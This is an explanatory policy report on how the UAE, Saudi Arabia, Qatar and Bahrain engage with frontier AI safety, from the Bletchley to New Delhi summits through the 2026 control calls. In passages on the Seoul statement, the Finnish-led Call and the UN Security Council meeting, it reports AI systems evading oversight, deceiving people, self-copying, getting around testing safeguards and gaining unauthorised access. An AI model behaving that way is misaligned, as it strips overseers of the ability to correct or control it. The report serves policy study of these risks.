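# Gulf states and frontier AI safety: summits, company commitments and US chip conditions

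## What is the frontier AI safety agenda, and who acts on AI in the Gulf?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar are oil and gas monarchies that are investing large amounts of state money in artificial intelligence (AI). They are building data centres, buying stakes in foreign AI companies and, especially in the UAE, training their own models. Since 2023 they have also joined, to different degrees, an international effort to stop the most capable AI models from causing harm on a very large scale. Their motives for joining are not obvious. A government might join because it fears the harm, because joining demands little of it and brings it closer to the United States and other AI powers, or for both reasons.

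### The frontier safety agenda

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on a very large scale, and most discussion of it concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A model might help an untrained person make a biological weapon, or let attackers break into power grids or banks faster than defenders can fix the weaknesses. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system that acts against their wishes. It could happen without a malicious user, and experts disagree more about how likely it is than they do about the other two risks.

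People who work on these dangers rely on testing, company rules and agreements between states. To test for dangerous capabilities, evaluators might ask a model long questions about pathogens and compare its answers with those of biologists, or run an "uplift trial" to see how much the model helps novices with a task. They have to try hard to elicit everything the model can do, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Companies run these tests, as do AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that study the risks of advanced models (some now have other names).

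A frontier safety framework is a company's published document saying which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. It centers on capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic, for example, set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with an undergraduate science background make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. As a model nears a threshold, the developer tightens security around the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model; anyone with a copy can run it) and restricts what users can get from the model. If those measures fall short, the developer is supposed to stop.

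Not every company has promised that last step. The evaluation group METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), counted twelve published frameworks. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. G42 of Abu Dhabi was the only Gulf company among the twelve. These commitments work best when the developer controls the weights. If the developer publishes them, as with an open-weight model, anyone can run or alter the model and the developer cannot recall it.

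The agreements between states come mainly from a series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The summit declarations are not binding. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed up to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntarily promising to set risk thresholds and publish how they will stay within them. Four more joined later. California's Senate Bill 53 has since made some of this a legal requirement, as large frontier developers must write, publish and comply with a framework.

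### Three meanings of "safe AI"

Gulf officials often use "safe", "responsible" or "trusted" AI for three different aims, which causes much of the confusion about the region's record. Suppose a model runs in an Abu Dhabi data centre. A specialist in AI ethics wants to know whether a bank that uses it treats loan applicants fairly and protects their data. A US export official wants to know whether a Chinese firm is secretly renting the chips it runs on. A frontier safety researcher wants to know whether the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The model could meet any two of these concerns and still fail on the third.

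Export officials are concerned with chip security. The US government requires an export licence, which is permission to ship a controlled product to a given buyer, for many sales of advanced AI chips. It worries about diversion, in which controlled chips, or access to them, pass from an approved buyer to a forbidden one. *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, from the UAE Embassy, describes an agreement behind Microsoft's 2024 investment in G42 that covers cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and "responsible AI". It also describes a G42 pilot that tracks workloads on American chips to verify who is using them. As described, such a system could catch a forbidden customer but not an approved one whose model had crossed a threshold for biological weapons. Chip security and frontier safety do overlap in one respect, since a well-guarded data centre also makes model weights harder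 to steal.

The region has written the most about ethics. Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens studied the national AI strategies of the six Gulf Cooperation Council states (the three discussed here plus Oman, Bahrain and Kuwait) in *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025). They found "soft regulation", with many ethical principles and few binding rules. All six states had taken part in UNESCO's non-binding 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, and none had joined the Council of Europe's binding AI treaty. The paper warns of "ethicswashing", meaning lofty declarations with little enforcement.

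That finding supports only limited conclusions about frontier safety, because Albous and colleagues measured the strategies largely against European regulation and data-protection law, and their documents run only to January 2025. A state with weak privacy law could still have a good laboratory for testing models, and a state with strong privacy law could just as easily lack one. Still, governments that prefer principles to binding rules on ethics may well do the same on catastrophic risk, which is a reason to examine what they do as well as the wording of what they sign.

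### Who decides in each state

Abu Dhabi, the largest and richest of the seven emirates, makes most of the UAE's important decisions on AI, and many of them trace back to Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother and national security adviser. He controls G42, the country's leading AI company, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). He chairs the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which develops and carries out Abu Dhabi's policy on AI research, infrastructure and investment (Abu Dhabi Media Office, *UAE President issues law establishing Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council*). *Abu Dhabi forms AI and Advanced Technology Council* (Middle East AI News, 2024) reports that he also chaired two of the emirate's sovereign funds when the council began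 work in January 2024.

The people around him each hold several posts. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the council's secretary general, runs the sovereign fund Mubadala, is vice chair of the technology investor MGX and chairs the trustees of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), according to Middle East AI News' *Two new members added to Abu Dhabi AI and technology council*. Mubadala and G42 founded MGX in 2024. It has raised $49 billion through an AI-focused fund and aims for more than $100 billion in assets, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi's MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*.

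Another council member, Faisal Al Bannai, has led the Advanced Technology Research Council, a separate Abu Dhabi government body. It is the parent of the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), the laboratory that makes the Falcon open-weight models. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, also sits on the council. The Abu Dhabi Media Office named both men in *UAE President issues a resolution reconstituting Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council*.

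So the head of G42, the company that any safety rule would affect first, helps make AI policy on a council whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, controls G42. If Sheikh Tahnoon took catastrophic risk seriously, he could change G42's practices far faster than a European minister could change a private firm's. If he did not, it is hard to see who else on the council would push for safety measures. The arrangement may also change. Hancock reports in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (2026) that G42, which Mubadala backs, held preliminary talks with US companies about selling a majority stake.

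Omar Al Olama, the UAE's best-known voice on AI, became the world's first minister for AI in 2017. He holds a federal post and is not a member of the Abu Dhabi council. His speeches are better evidence of what the UAE wants to tell the world about AI than of what G42 or TII will do.

Saudi Arabia divides the work more conventionally, between a government agency and a state company. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), established by royal decree in 2019, handles policy and represents the kingdom abroad. Humain, a company launched in May 2025, builds data centres, runs cloud services and develops models. The Public Investment Fund, the roughly $900 billion sovereign fund that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs, owns 51% of Humain. The state oil company Aramco took the other 49% in November 2026 and is investing about $2.6 billion in cash, as Abdel Azim reported in *Saudi Aramco acquires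 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (2026). Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, hopes to list the company in Riyadh and New York by 2029. A listing would bring audited disclosure, which the Gulf's AI companies now largely lack.

Qatar came later and has fewer organisations involved. Its Ministry of Communications and Information Technology makes AI policy. The Qatar Investment Authority, the sovereign fund, supplies the money and set up Qai as a national AI company in December 2025. *Qatar Investment Authority consolidates domestic portfolio* (Sergie, 2026) reports that the fund has since moved more than 40 firms into a new division. Qai's place in the fund's structure may therefore have changed.

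### How much computing power they plan

Builders state a data centre's size in electrical power. One gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

The U.S. Department of Commerce, in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), presented a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, led by G42, as the largest such deployment outside the United States. Zanon wrote in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) that at full capacity the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

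Much less of the campus exists so far than is planned. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster costing $30 billion that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners. Reuters puts the capacity due in 2026 at 200 MW, while the UAE Embassy gives 500 MW for the campus; the figures may cover different things. After Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, officials began to consider spreading the later phases across the country and putting some buildings underground, people familiar with the matter told Reuters in a story carried by The Straits Times. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

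In September 2026 Hancock gave the Saudi company Humain's plan as 1.9 GW of data centre capacity by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. By November Humain had raised its 2030 target to 3 GW. All the data centres in the kingdom totalled 467 MW early in 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021. The projects under way are closer to that size than to Humain's targets. Humain and DataVolt have started on the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus on the Red Sea, MEED reported in *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). A state infrastructure fund has lent Humain $667 million under a framework meant to support 250 MW, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

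A comparable total for Qatar is missing. Qai is installing AI chips with the local data-centre operator MEEZA (Gulf Times, *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services*, 2026) and is backing a large data centre in Britain (The Peninsula, *Qai builds strong global AI partnerships through major UK data centre project*, 2026).

Gigawatts of computing capacity are a poor measure of who will develop frontier models. Humain added 84 MW to its plans with Nvidia in October 2026, of which 50 MW was for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Much of the Gulf's role may be as a host for data centres and an investor. A host can decide who gets access and an investor can attach conditions to its money, but the developer normally tests the model.

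### Telling concern from positioning

A signature on a non-binding declaration is weak evidence that a government is worried about an AI catastrophe, because an indifferent government would sign it too. Better evidence would be actions that an indifferent government probably wouldn't take. This report uses four questions to identify them.

The act must leave the actor worse off overall, whether through spending money, delaying a model, refusing a customer or quarrelling with an ally. A company that pays for a monitoring system and receives American chips in return doesn't meet this test, because the deal would have made sense whatever its owners believed about catastrophic risk.

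Lasting capacity means trained staff with a budget, access to models before release, and legal powers that survive a change of minister. A conference leaves little of this behind. A small team that can evaluate models for biological-weapons risks is stronger evidence of commitment to safety than a large summit pavilion, partly because hardly anyone abroad would notice the team, so a government is less likely to fund it for prestige.

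The third question is whether officials also raise the danger at home, in Arabic, in national strategies and in instructions to their own agencies. Warnings given only to foreign audiences look more like diplomacy. But Gulf rulers can set policy without first winning a public argument, so silence at home is weaker evidence of indifference than it would be in a democracy.

The last question is whether signatories followed up. A company that promised a framework should have published one, applied it to its next model and reported the results. It is fair to compare the company with other signatories, whose record is mediocre. Twenty companies had made the Seoul commitments by December 2025, but *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists only twelve published frameworks. A state missing from a list of signatories may have refused to sign, but the organisers may also never have asked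 it, or it may have signed after the list came out.

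## What did Gulf governments sign at the AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi?

The UAE signed a text at each of the four AI summits between 2023 and 2026. Saudi Arabia signed texts from three of them, and Qatar signed none. The Seoul summit produced two main texts, one from national leaders and one from ministers, and the UAE and Saudi Arabia signed only the ministers' text.

| Text | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar | Wording on severe risk |
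|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | "Catastrophic" harm, from misuse or from problems of control |
| Seoul Declaration and annex (leaders), 21 May 2024 | No | No | No | Support for safety institutes and shared research, but no specific dangers |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | Chemical and biological weapons; models that evade human oversight |
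| Paris statement, February 2025 | Yes | No | No | A general call for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | None |

A "no" in the table does not necessarily mean that a government refused to sign. New Zealand, for example, attended the Bletchley summit but did not add its name to the declaration until almost a year later. The Paris row uses the first list of signatories, from February 2025.

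### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. They accepted that the most capable models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, but also listed "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which means something close to loss of control.

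The signatories' commitments were less specific than their warnings. Each government agreed to help identify shared risks and build its own policies to address them, including safety-testing tools and public bodies with the skills to use them. But the policies could differ with "national circumstances", and the signatories set no deadlines. Soliman (2023), in *AI global governance regime gradually taking shape*, complained that the declaration lacked specific policy goals and was modest compared with the EU's AI Act.

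The National's *Bletchley Declaration targets 'harms' in a new age of AI* includes a photograph of Omar Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister, at Bletchley Park. The official list of attendees, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes Abu Dhabi's TII under academia and civil society but does not include Qatar.

Saudi Arabia sent Abdullah Al-Ghamdi, the president of SDAIA, its data and AI authority, to the Bletchley summit. He spoke of the need for a shared understanding of frontier risks, then discussed health and education, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia affirms commitment to AI for humanity* (2023). His examples were a screening test for diabetic eye disease with an accuracy of up to 92%, work on detecting breast cancer, and a programme with Google Cloud to train 25,000 women in AI skills. Some of this followed the summit programme, which included a session on sharing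 the opportunities of AI, but his side meetings had a similar focus. He discussed bilateral cooperation with a British minister, AI ethics and development goals with UNESCO, and the kingdom's Vision 2030 economic plan with Singapore, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia is one of 28 countries to sign Bletchley Declaration* (2023).

Eric Xing, the president of MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi's AI university, also welcomed the declaration but doubted its central warning. The following week, in Arab News' *Experts hail Gulf involvement in groundbreaking AI agreement* (2023), he said he was "very happy" that the hosts had invited Middle Eastern countries. He took the invitation as recognition that the region contributed to the technology as well as buying it. But he did not want fear of AI to be "overplayed". He argued that AI was software running inside a computer, and so was safer than some breakthroughs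 in the physical sciences, which can leak into the world more easily. This doesn't answer the declaration's worry about biotechnology, because a person could follow a model's instructions in a laboratory. Xing did not speak for the government, but his reaction suggests that people in Abu Dhabi saw value in being included, whatever they thought of the danger.

### Two levels at Seoul, May 2024

The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity*, from the ministers' meeting of 22 May 2024, is the most specific text on catastrophic risk that any Gulf state signed at the four summits. In it, 27 countries and the EU described two kinds of "severe risk". A model might meaningfully help non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by getting around its safeguards, manipulating and deceiving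 people, or copying and adapting itself without permission.

The ministers also planned to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless someone reduced them, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. These thresholds are the same idea as the capability thresholds in company frameworks, except that governments would help set them.

Two other passages matter more to the UAE than to most signatories, because Abu Dhabi has its own AI developers. The ministers recognised their role in establishing frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models in their own jurisdictions, and their increasing role in promoting credible outside evaluation of locally developed models that could pose severe risks. If TII built a Falcon model powerful enough to qualify, the UAE government would, by its own account, have a part in getting outsiders to test it. "Recognise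 our role" is weak language, and the passage on evaluations applies only to models that might be dangerous, but the two passages still give a fairly concrete standard for judging what the UAE does at home.

Signing was also at least partly a choice. China took part in the ministers' discussions in person but is not among the signatories in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The UAE and Saudi Arabia could presumably also have taken part without signing.

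Al-Ghamdi again represented Saudi Arabia, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins global leaders at Seoul summit* (2024). Arab News' *SDAIA chief calls for strong legal frameworks to mitigate AI risks* (2024) reports that in his roundtable remarks he praised open-source AI and asked for strict data-protection laws and common international standards for data. He also called for governance to "overcome risks", but the risks he specified concerned privacy and data security. His praise for open source is in some tension with the statement his government signed, because nobody can recall an open-weight model from someone trying to make a weapon. Other governments have held both positions, and Al-Ghamdi may not have had models capable of helping with that in mind.

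The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the UAE government, G42 and TII as participants but does not name any delegates. Companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the same summit.

#### Why the Gulf states were not in the leaders' group

A smaller group had met online the day before: the leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. They issued the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024), which backed creating and expanding AI safety institutes. Its annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), said the institutes could share information about models' capabilities and risks, monitor safety incidents, and jointly build evaluations and data sets. The leaders wanted "an international network among key partners",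 and the annex became the basis for a network of safety institutes.

The leaders did not mention biological weapons or models that evade oversight, so the UAE and Saudi Arabia signed the clearer warning, while the smaller group signed the plan for practical cooperation on testing. The ministers also expected their safety institutes "or other relevant institutions" to share evaluation data sets where appropriate, but a government that wanted to join the testing work from the start was better placed in the leaders' group.

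No Gulf state was in it, almost certainly because the hosts did not invite one. South Korea's presidential office said the hosts had invited the leaders of the G7 countries, Australia and Singapore, according to Michigan Public's *World leaders seek unity on AI at virtual summit* (2024). *Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's Participation in the Artificial Intelligence Seoul Summit* (2024), from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, also describes him as attending at the hosts' invitation.

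The group also predated the Seoul summit. On the second day at Bletchley, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had held a session on safety testing with the heads of leading AI companies and a small set of governments. The chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists the same ten countries and the EU that later signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul. A South Korean official said in Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office* that China was not invited to the leaders' session because the hosts had discussed invitations mainly among those who attended the previous year's summit at Bletchley. China had been at Bletchley, so the official presumably meant the small session.

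The UAE and Saudi Arabia were very probably not invited, though this is an inference, since none of these officials mentioned the Gulf. Their absence is therefore not evidence that they were reluctant to cooperate on safety science. It is unclear whether they would have accepted an invitation, because the leaders' declaration includes a call to "protect and promote democratic values", which would be awkward for a Gulf monarchy to sign.

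Qatar's communications minister, Mohammed bin Ali Al Mannai, was in Seoul with a delegation of senior officials on the same days as the summit, but attended a parallel forum. *Qatar Participates in Global Forum on AI Safety* (2024), from Qatar's Ministry of Communications and Information Technology, describes a high-level roundtable he joined on sharing the benefits of AI and making its governance more inclusive. He also met his South Korean counterpart to discuss cooperation.

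Qatar was probably left out of the ministers' session because of how the hosts chose countries. They invited about 30, according to *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The UK government's summit programme describes these as the countries taking part in the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that grew out of Bletchley. Qatar had not been at Bletchley, so it may not have had the chance to sign in Seoul. Al Mannai's trip shows that Qatar was interested in how other countries would govern AI, but it is much weaker evidence of interest in severe risk, which was not the subject of his roundtable.

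### Paris, February 2025

Britain held an AI Safety Summit, but by the third summit, which France hosted with India as co-chair, the title had changed to AI Action Summit. The change had begun in Seoul, where a South Korean security official told reporters that the agenda had grown to include "innovation and inclusivity".

The Paris statement is mostly about narrowing inequalities, helping developing countries build AI capacity, and open models. In the copy from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), "safe" is one of six qualities the signatories wanted AI to have, alongside "human rights based, human-centric, ethical" and "secure and trustworthy". A government could agree to all this without accepting that AI might cause a catastrophe.

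The list of 58 countries that CNW (2025), a Canadian newswire, published with the Paris summit statement includes the UAE but not Saudi Arabia or Qatar. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign, and Vice President JD Vance explained American reservations in a speech at the summit, according to Times of Oman's *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (2025).

The UAE endorsed the Paris statement, which the United States, its most important supplier of AI chips, had rejected, but there is little sign that this harmed the UAE. Later in 2025 the Emirati and American presidents appeared together to unveil the giant data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The statement had so little to do with severe risk that signing it would have been poor evidence of concern about such risk even if it had harmed the UAE.

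Saudi Arabia's absence from the first list is harder to explain. The Saudi Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) reported that Al-Ghamdi was in the kingdom's delegation at the opening. The Saudis may have wanted to stay close to Washington, or their officials may not have approved the text in time. An objection to the safety wording seems the least likely reason, because the kingdom had signed much stronger wording in Seoul nine months earlier. Attending without signing was not unusual. The French presidency counted participants from more than 100 countries in the *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), although these included companies, researchers and civil society groups as well as governments.

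### New Delhi, February 2026

India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and organised it around seven themes, including economic growth, skills, science and access to AI resources. NewsX (2026) reported that India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called it a "grand success" that had secured more than $250 billion in commitments to invest in infrastructure.

When India announced the declaration, The National (2026) counted 86 countries, including the UAE, and two international organisations. The official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has since reached 90 countries, plus the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. It includes the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Oman, but not Qatar, Bahrain or Kuwait.

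The declaration does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "harm". The section closest to the subject, "Secure and Trusted AI", covers the security of AI systems, industry-led measures and a shared collection of technical tools and benchmarks. It also states that understanding "the potential security aspects" of AI remains important, but does not specify them. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration. The text, produced seven months before the September 2026 call to control frontier AI models, includes nothing about controlling them and does not mention the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul.

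At Bletchley in 2023, the UAE and Saudi Arabia joined 26 other countries in endorsing a warning about catastrophic harm from AI. In Seoul they accepted that governments had some responsibility for testing dangerous models. In New Delhi they joined Iran, Russia, China, the United States and most of Europe in supporting the wider spread of AI. Both states had good commercial reasons to sign the New Delhi declaration, given their AI investments, so signing it is weak evidence that they were concerned about catastrophic risk.

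A short guest list plausibly explains Qatar's absence at Bletchley and in Seoul. That explanation is less plausible for its absence from a declaration that Fiji, Cuba and Liechtenstein all joined. But this absence reveals almost nothing about Qatar's view of frontier safety, because the declaration hardly touches the subject.

It would be unfair to blame the Gulf states for the drift, because Britain, South Korea, France and India set the agendas, and many governments that had signed the Seoul statement also signed the New Delhi one. A fairer criticism is that the UAE and Saudi Arabia could go along with each new agenda without having to choose between them.

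### The International AI Safety Report and later summits

One product of the summits, the International AI Safety Report, still covers severe risk. It began as a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI that governments backed at Bletchley. Participating countries nominate experts to a panel that advises the report's writers.

SDAIA helped prepare the 2026 edition, for the second year running, according to Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Participates in Drafting the International AI Safety Report 2026*. The UAE was probably also involved by the Seoul summit, because it joined the ministers' session that the hosts had organised around the report's 30 participating countries.

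This work is slightly better evidence of interest than a signature, because someone has to read drafts about biological weapons and loss of control and may bring that knowledge back to a ministry. But nominating an expert takes little effort, and a seat on the panel doesn't mean the expert changed the report's conclusions. The Saudi announcement was also partly promotional, presenting the kingdom's participation as a way to "affirm its leading role in supporting responsible innovation". A better sign of influence would be a finding from the report that reappeared in Saudi rules or in SDAIA's instructions to other agencies.

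The summit texts leave it unclear whether a Gulf state will host a later meeting. The New Delhi signatories did not name a next host, whereas the Seoul ministers had named France. Hosting would show more about a Gulf government's priorities than another signature would, because each host so far has reshaped the agenda, and the government would have to decide how much of it to give to severe risk and how much to investment.

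The UAE has also joined a separate series of meetings explicitly about supply chains. At the second Pax Silica Summit in Washington, it signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunities with 35 other countries, according to Dubai Eye 103.8's *UAE joins global AI initiative at Washington summit*. Saeed Al Hajeri, a minister of state, led a delegation that included G42, its cloud subsidiary Core42, the investor MGX and the telecommunications regulator.

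## Which Gulf states backed the September 2026 call to control frontier AI models?

The UAE and Bahrain backed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which the leaders of Norway and Finland launched on 21 September 2026. Its demands go further than anything in the summit texts. Saudi Arabia and Qatar were not on the first list of signatories.

Three months earlier, the UAE, Bahrain and Qatar had signed an American-led statement supporting "pro-growth" AI regulation. In November, France launched its own declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, and Bahrain was the only Gulf state on its first list of supporters.

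| Text | UAE | Bahrain | Qatar | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, June 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No report of signing |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Not on first list | Not on first list |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November 2026 | Not on first list | Yes | Not on first list | Not on first list |

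### What the Call demands

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) says that capable AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, though it gives no examples. It adds that leading scientists and executives are warning that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. The signatories were responding to problems of control that they believed had already occurred, whereas governments at Bletchley in 2023 had treated such problems mainly as a possibility.

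The signatories' first demand is that companies adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before a model's release and independent evaluation by qualified evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. An outsider who can only chat with the finished product may miss abilities that its safeguards hide. But the signatories did not specify who would make the testing mandatory or what should happen to a model that failed.

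The second demand is for governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. None of the Gulf states was in the small group that planned the network of safety institutes at Seoul, and the Call would give them and other outsiders a claim on the same expertise.

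The third demand is that UN member states build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. If a developer's tests showed today that a new model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the company would mostly decide what to do under its own framework. With such an institution, governments would meet to discuss it. But they would first have to agree on the thresholds. Ministers at Seoul in 2024 planned to do this, but the plan was gone from the summit text by New Delhi. The signatories also asked states only to "explore" creating the institution.

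### Who signed, and who could still sign

The first list covers 20 countries and the European Commission. Presidents and prime ministers signed for most of them, while foreign ministers signed for the UAE, Bahrain and Türkiye. The Emirati signatory, Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also a deputy prime minister and a brother of the president and of Sheikh Tahnoon, who controls G42. So the UAE's endorsement came from near the top of the state, but other people would have to act on the first demand, because the foreign ministry runs neither G42 nor TII.

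The UAE does not appear to have published its reasons for signing. It said more about Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains, which the UAE Embassy in Washington said reinforced a shared principle that AI's future "must be grounded in trust and resilient global partnerships". A government that wanted its companies to take the Call seriously would have had reason to explain it at home, but governments sign many joint statements without explaining them, and this one is only a few months old.

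UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the initiative, according to TradeArabia's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The largest AI powers did not join at first. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as missing on 22 September. It also counted 21 countries backing the call, so one more may have joined after the Finnish president's office published its list.

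The UAE and Bahrain endorsed these demands on the first day. There is no comparable evidence for Saudi Arabia or Qatar, though the Call remained open to other leaders and either may have endorsed it since. Little can be inferred about their views from their absence from the first list. France was missing too, and it led a Security Council meeting on the same dangers two days later and launched the Paris Call within seven weeks. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in the week of the launch that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement.

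### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France, which held the Council's presidency that month, convened a high-level meeting on AI and international security. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, told the meeting that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as three major threats.

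The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, supported some of what the Call's signatories wanted. Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and a fast system for reporting incidents. Amodei proposed evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess frontier models, and narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

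The major powers were less encouraging. *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), a Reuters report published by Arab News, described differences between the United States and China over regulation. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Russia's representative wanted each state to decide on its own controls. China's ambassador called for giving development and security equal weight.

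Bahrain had a seat at this meeting because it began a two-year term on the Council in January 2026. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar were not members and could have spoken only if the Council had invited them. Xinhua's Chinese-language report quotes officials from the five permanent members and nobody from the Gulf. This is weak evidence that Bahrain stayed silent, because news agencies often leave out what smaller members say. Council members normally speak at such meetings, so Bahrain probably did. Its remarks might include its reasons for signing two days earlier, which are otherwise missing.

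The meeting suggests that the UAE and Bahrain risked little by endorsing the Call. Washington and Moscow were both unenthusiastic about international controls, so a new institution with real powers was unlikely to appear soon. A government could support exploring one without expecting inspectors at its own data centres.

### Bahrain and the Paris Call

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) is more detailed. Its signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework would focus on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from growing autonomy or misalignment, "including loss of control". They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a public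 repository, which might hold testing protocols and risk assessments.

They also partly addressed a gap in the September text, which did not say who would make testing mandatory. Developers would comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent outside evaluation. This is much closer to ordinary regulation, though so far only in writing. The published versions differ slightly on how urgent verification is. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes it among the areas needing "tangible and immediate results", while the Canadian copy leaves it out of the same list.

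The declaration credits the Call for Control with helping to lay the groundwork, but far fewer states initially signed the Call: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms, but that the text sets no shared limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call lacked enforcement power.

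Fifteen of the 20 countries behind the September Call were missing from the Paris list, including Germany, Singapore and Australia, so the UAE's absence is not unusual. The UAE may not have been invited, or may have needed more time. American reluctance may also explain its absence, since the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions but the United States did not sign. But the UAE had signed the Paris summit statement in February 2025 after the United States refused to. G42 and TII are not on the list either, although OpenAI and Microsoft, two of G42's most important partners, are.

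Qatar had recent contact with the host. The Élysée published a joint French-Qatari statement on President Emmanuel Macron's visit to Doha on 21 October, less than three weeks before the launch. This contact makes it less likely that Qatar was overlooked, but it does not show that Macron asked Qatar to sign.

Bahrain's record is the most consistent in the Gulf. It endorsed both safety texts on the day they appeared, though it had signed none of the main summit declarations. It also has the least at stake, because it has no known developer of frontier models. Mandatory testing would fall entirely on other countries' companies, while Bahrain would gain from safer models and access to the results. The UAE endorsed fewer safety commitments in the autumn, but they might one day apply to its own companies, so the September Call could constrain it more than Bahrain. If G42 and TII remain well behind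 the frontier, however, the call places almost no burden on the UAE for now.

### What the June statement commits its signatories to

The UAE, Qatar and Bahrain signed the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership in Washington in June 2026, at the second Pax Silica Summit. They were among 35 signatories, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). Bahrain's ambassador signed even though Bahrain had not yet formally joined Pax Silica.

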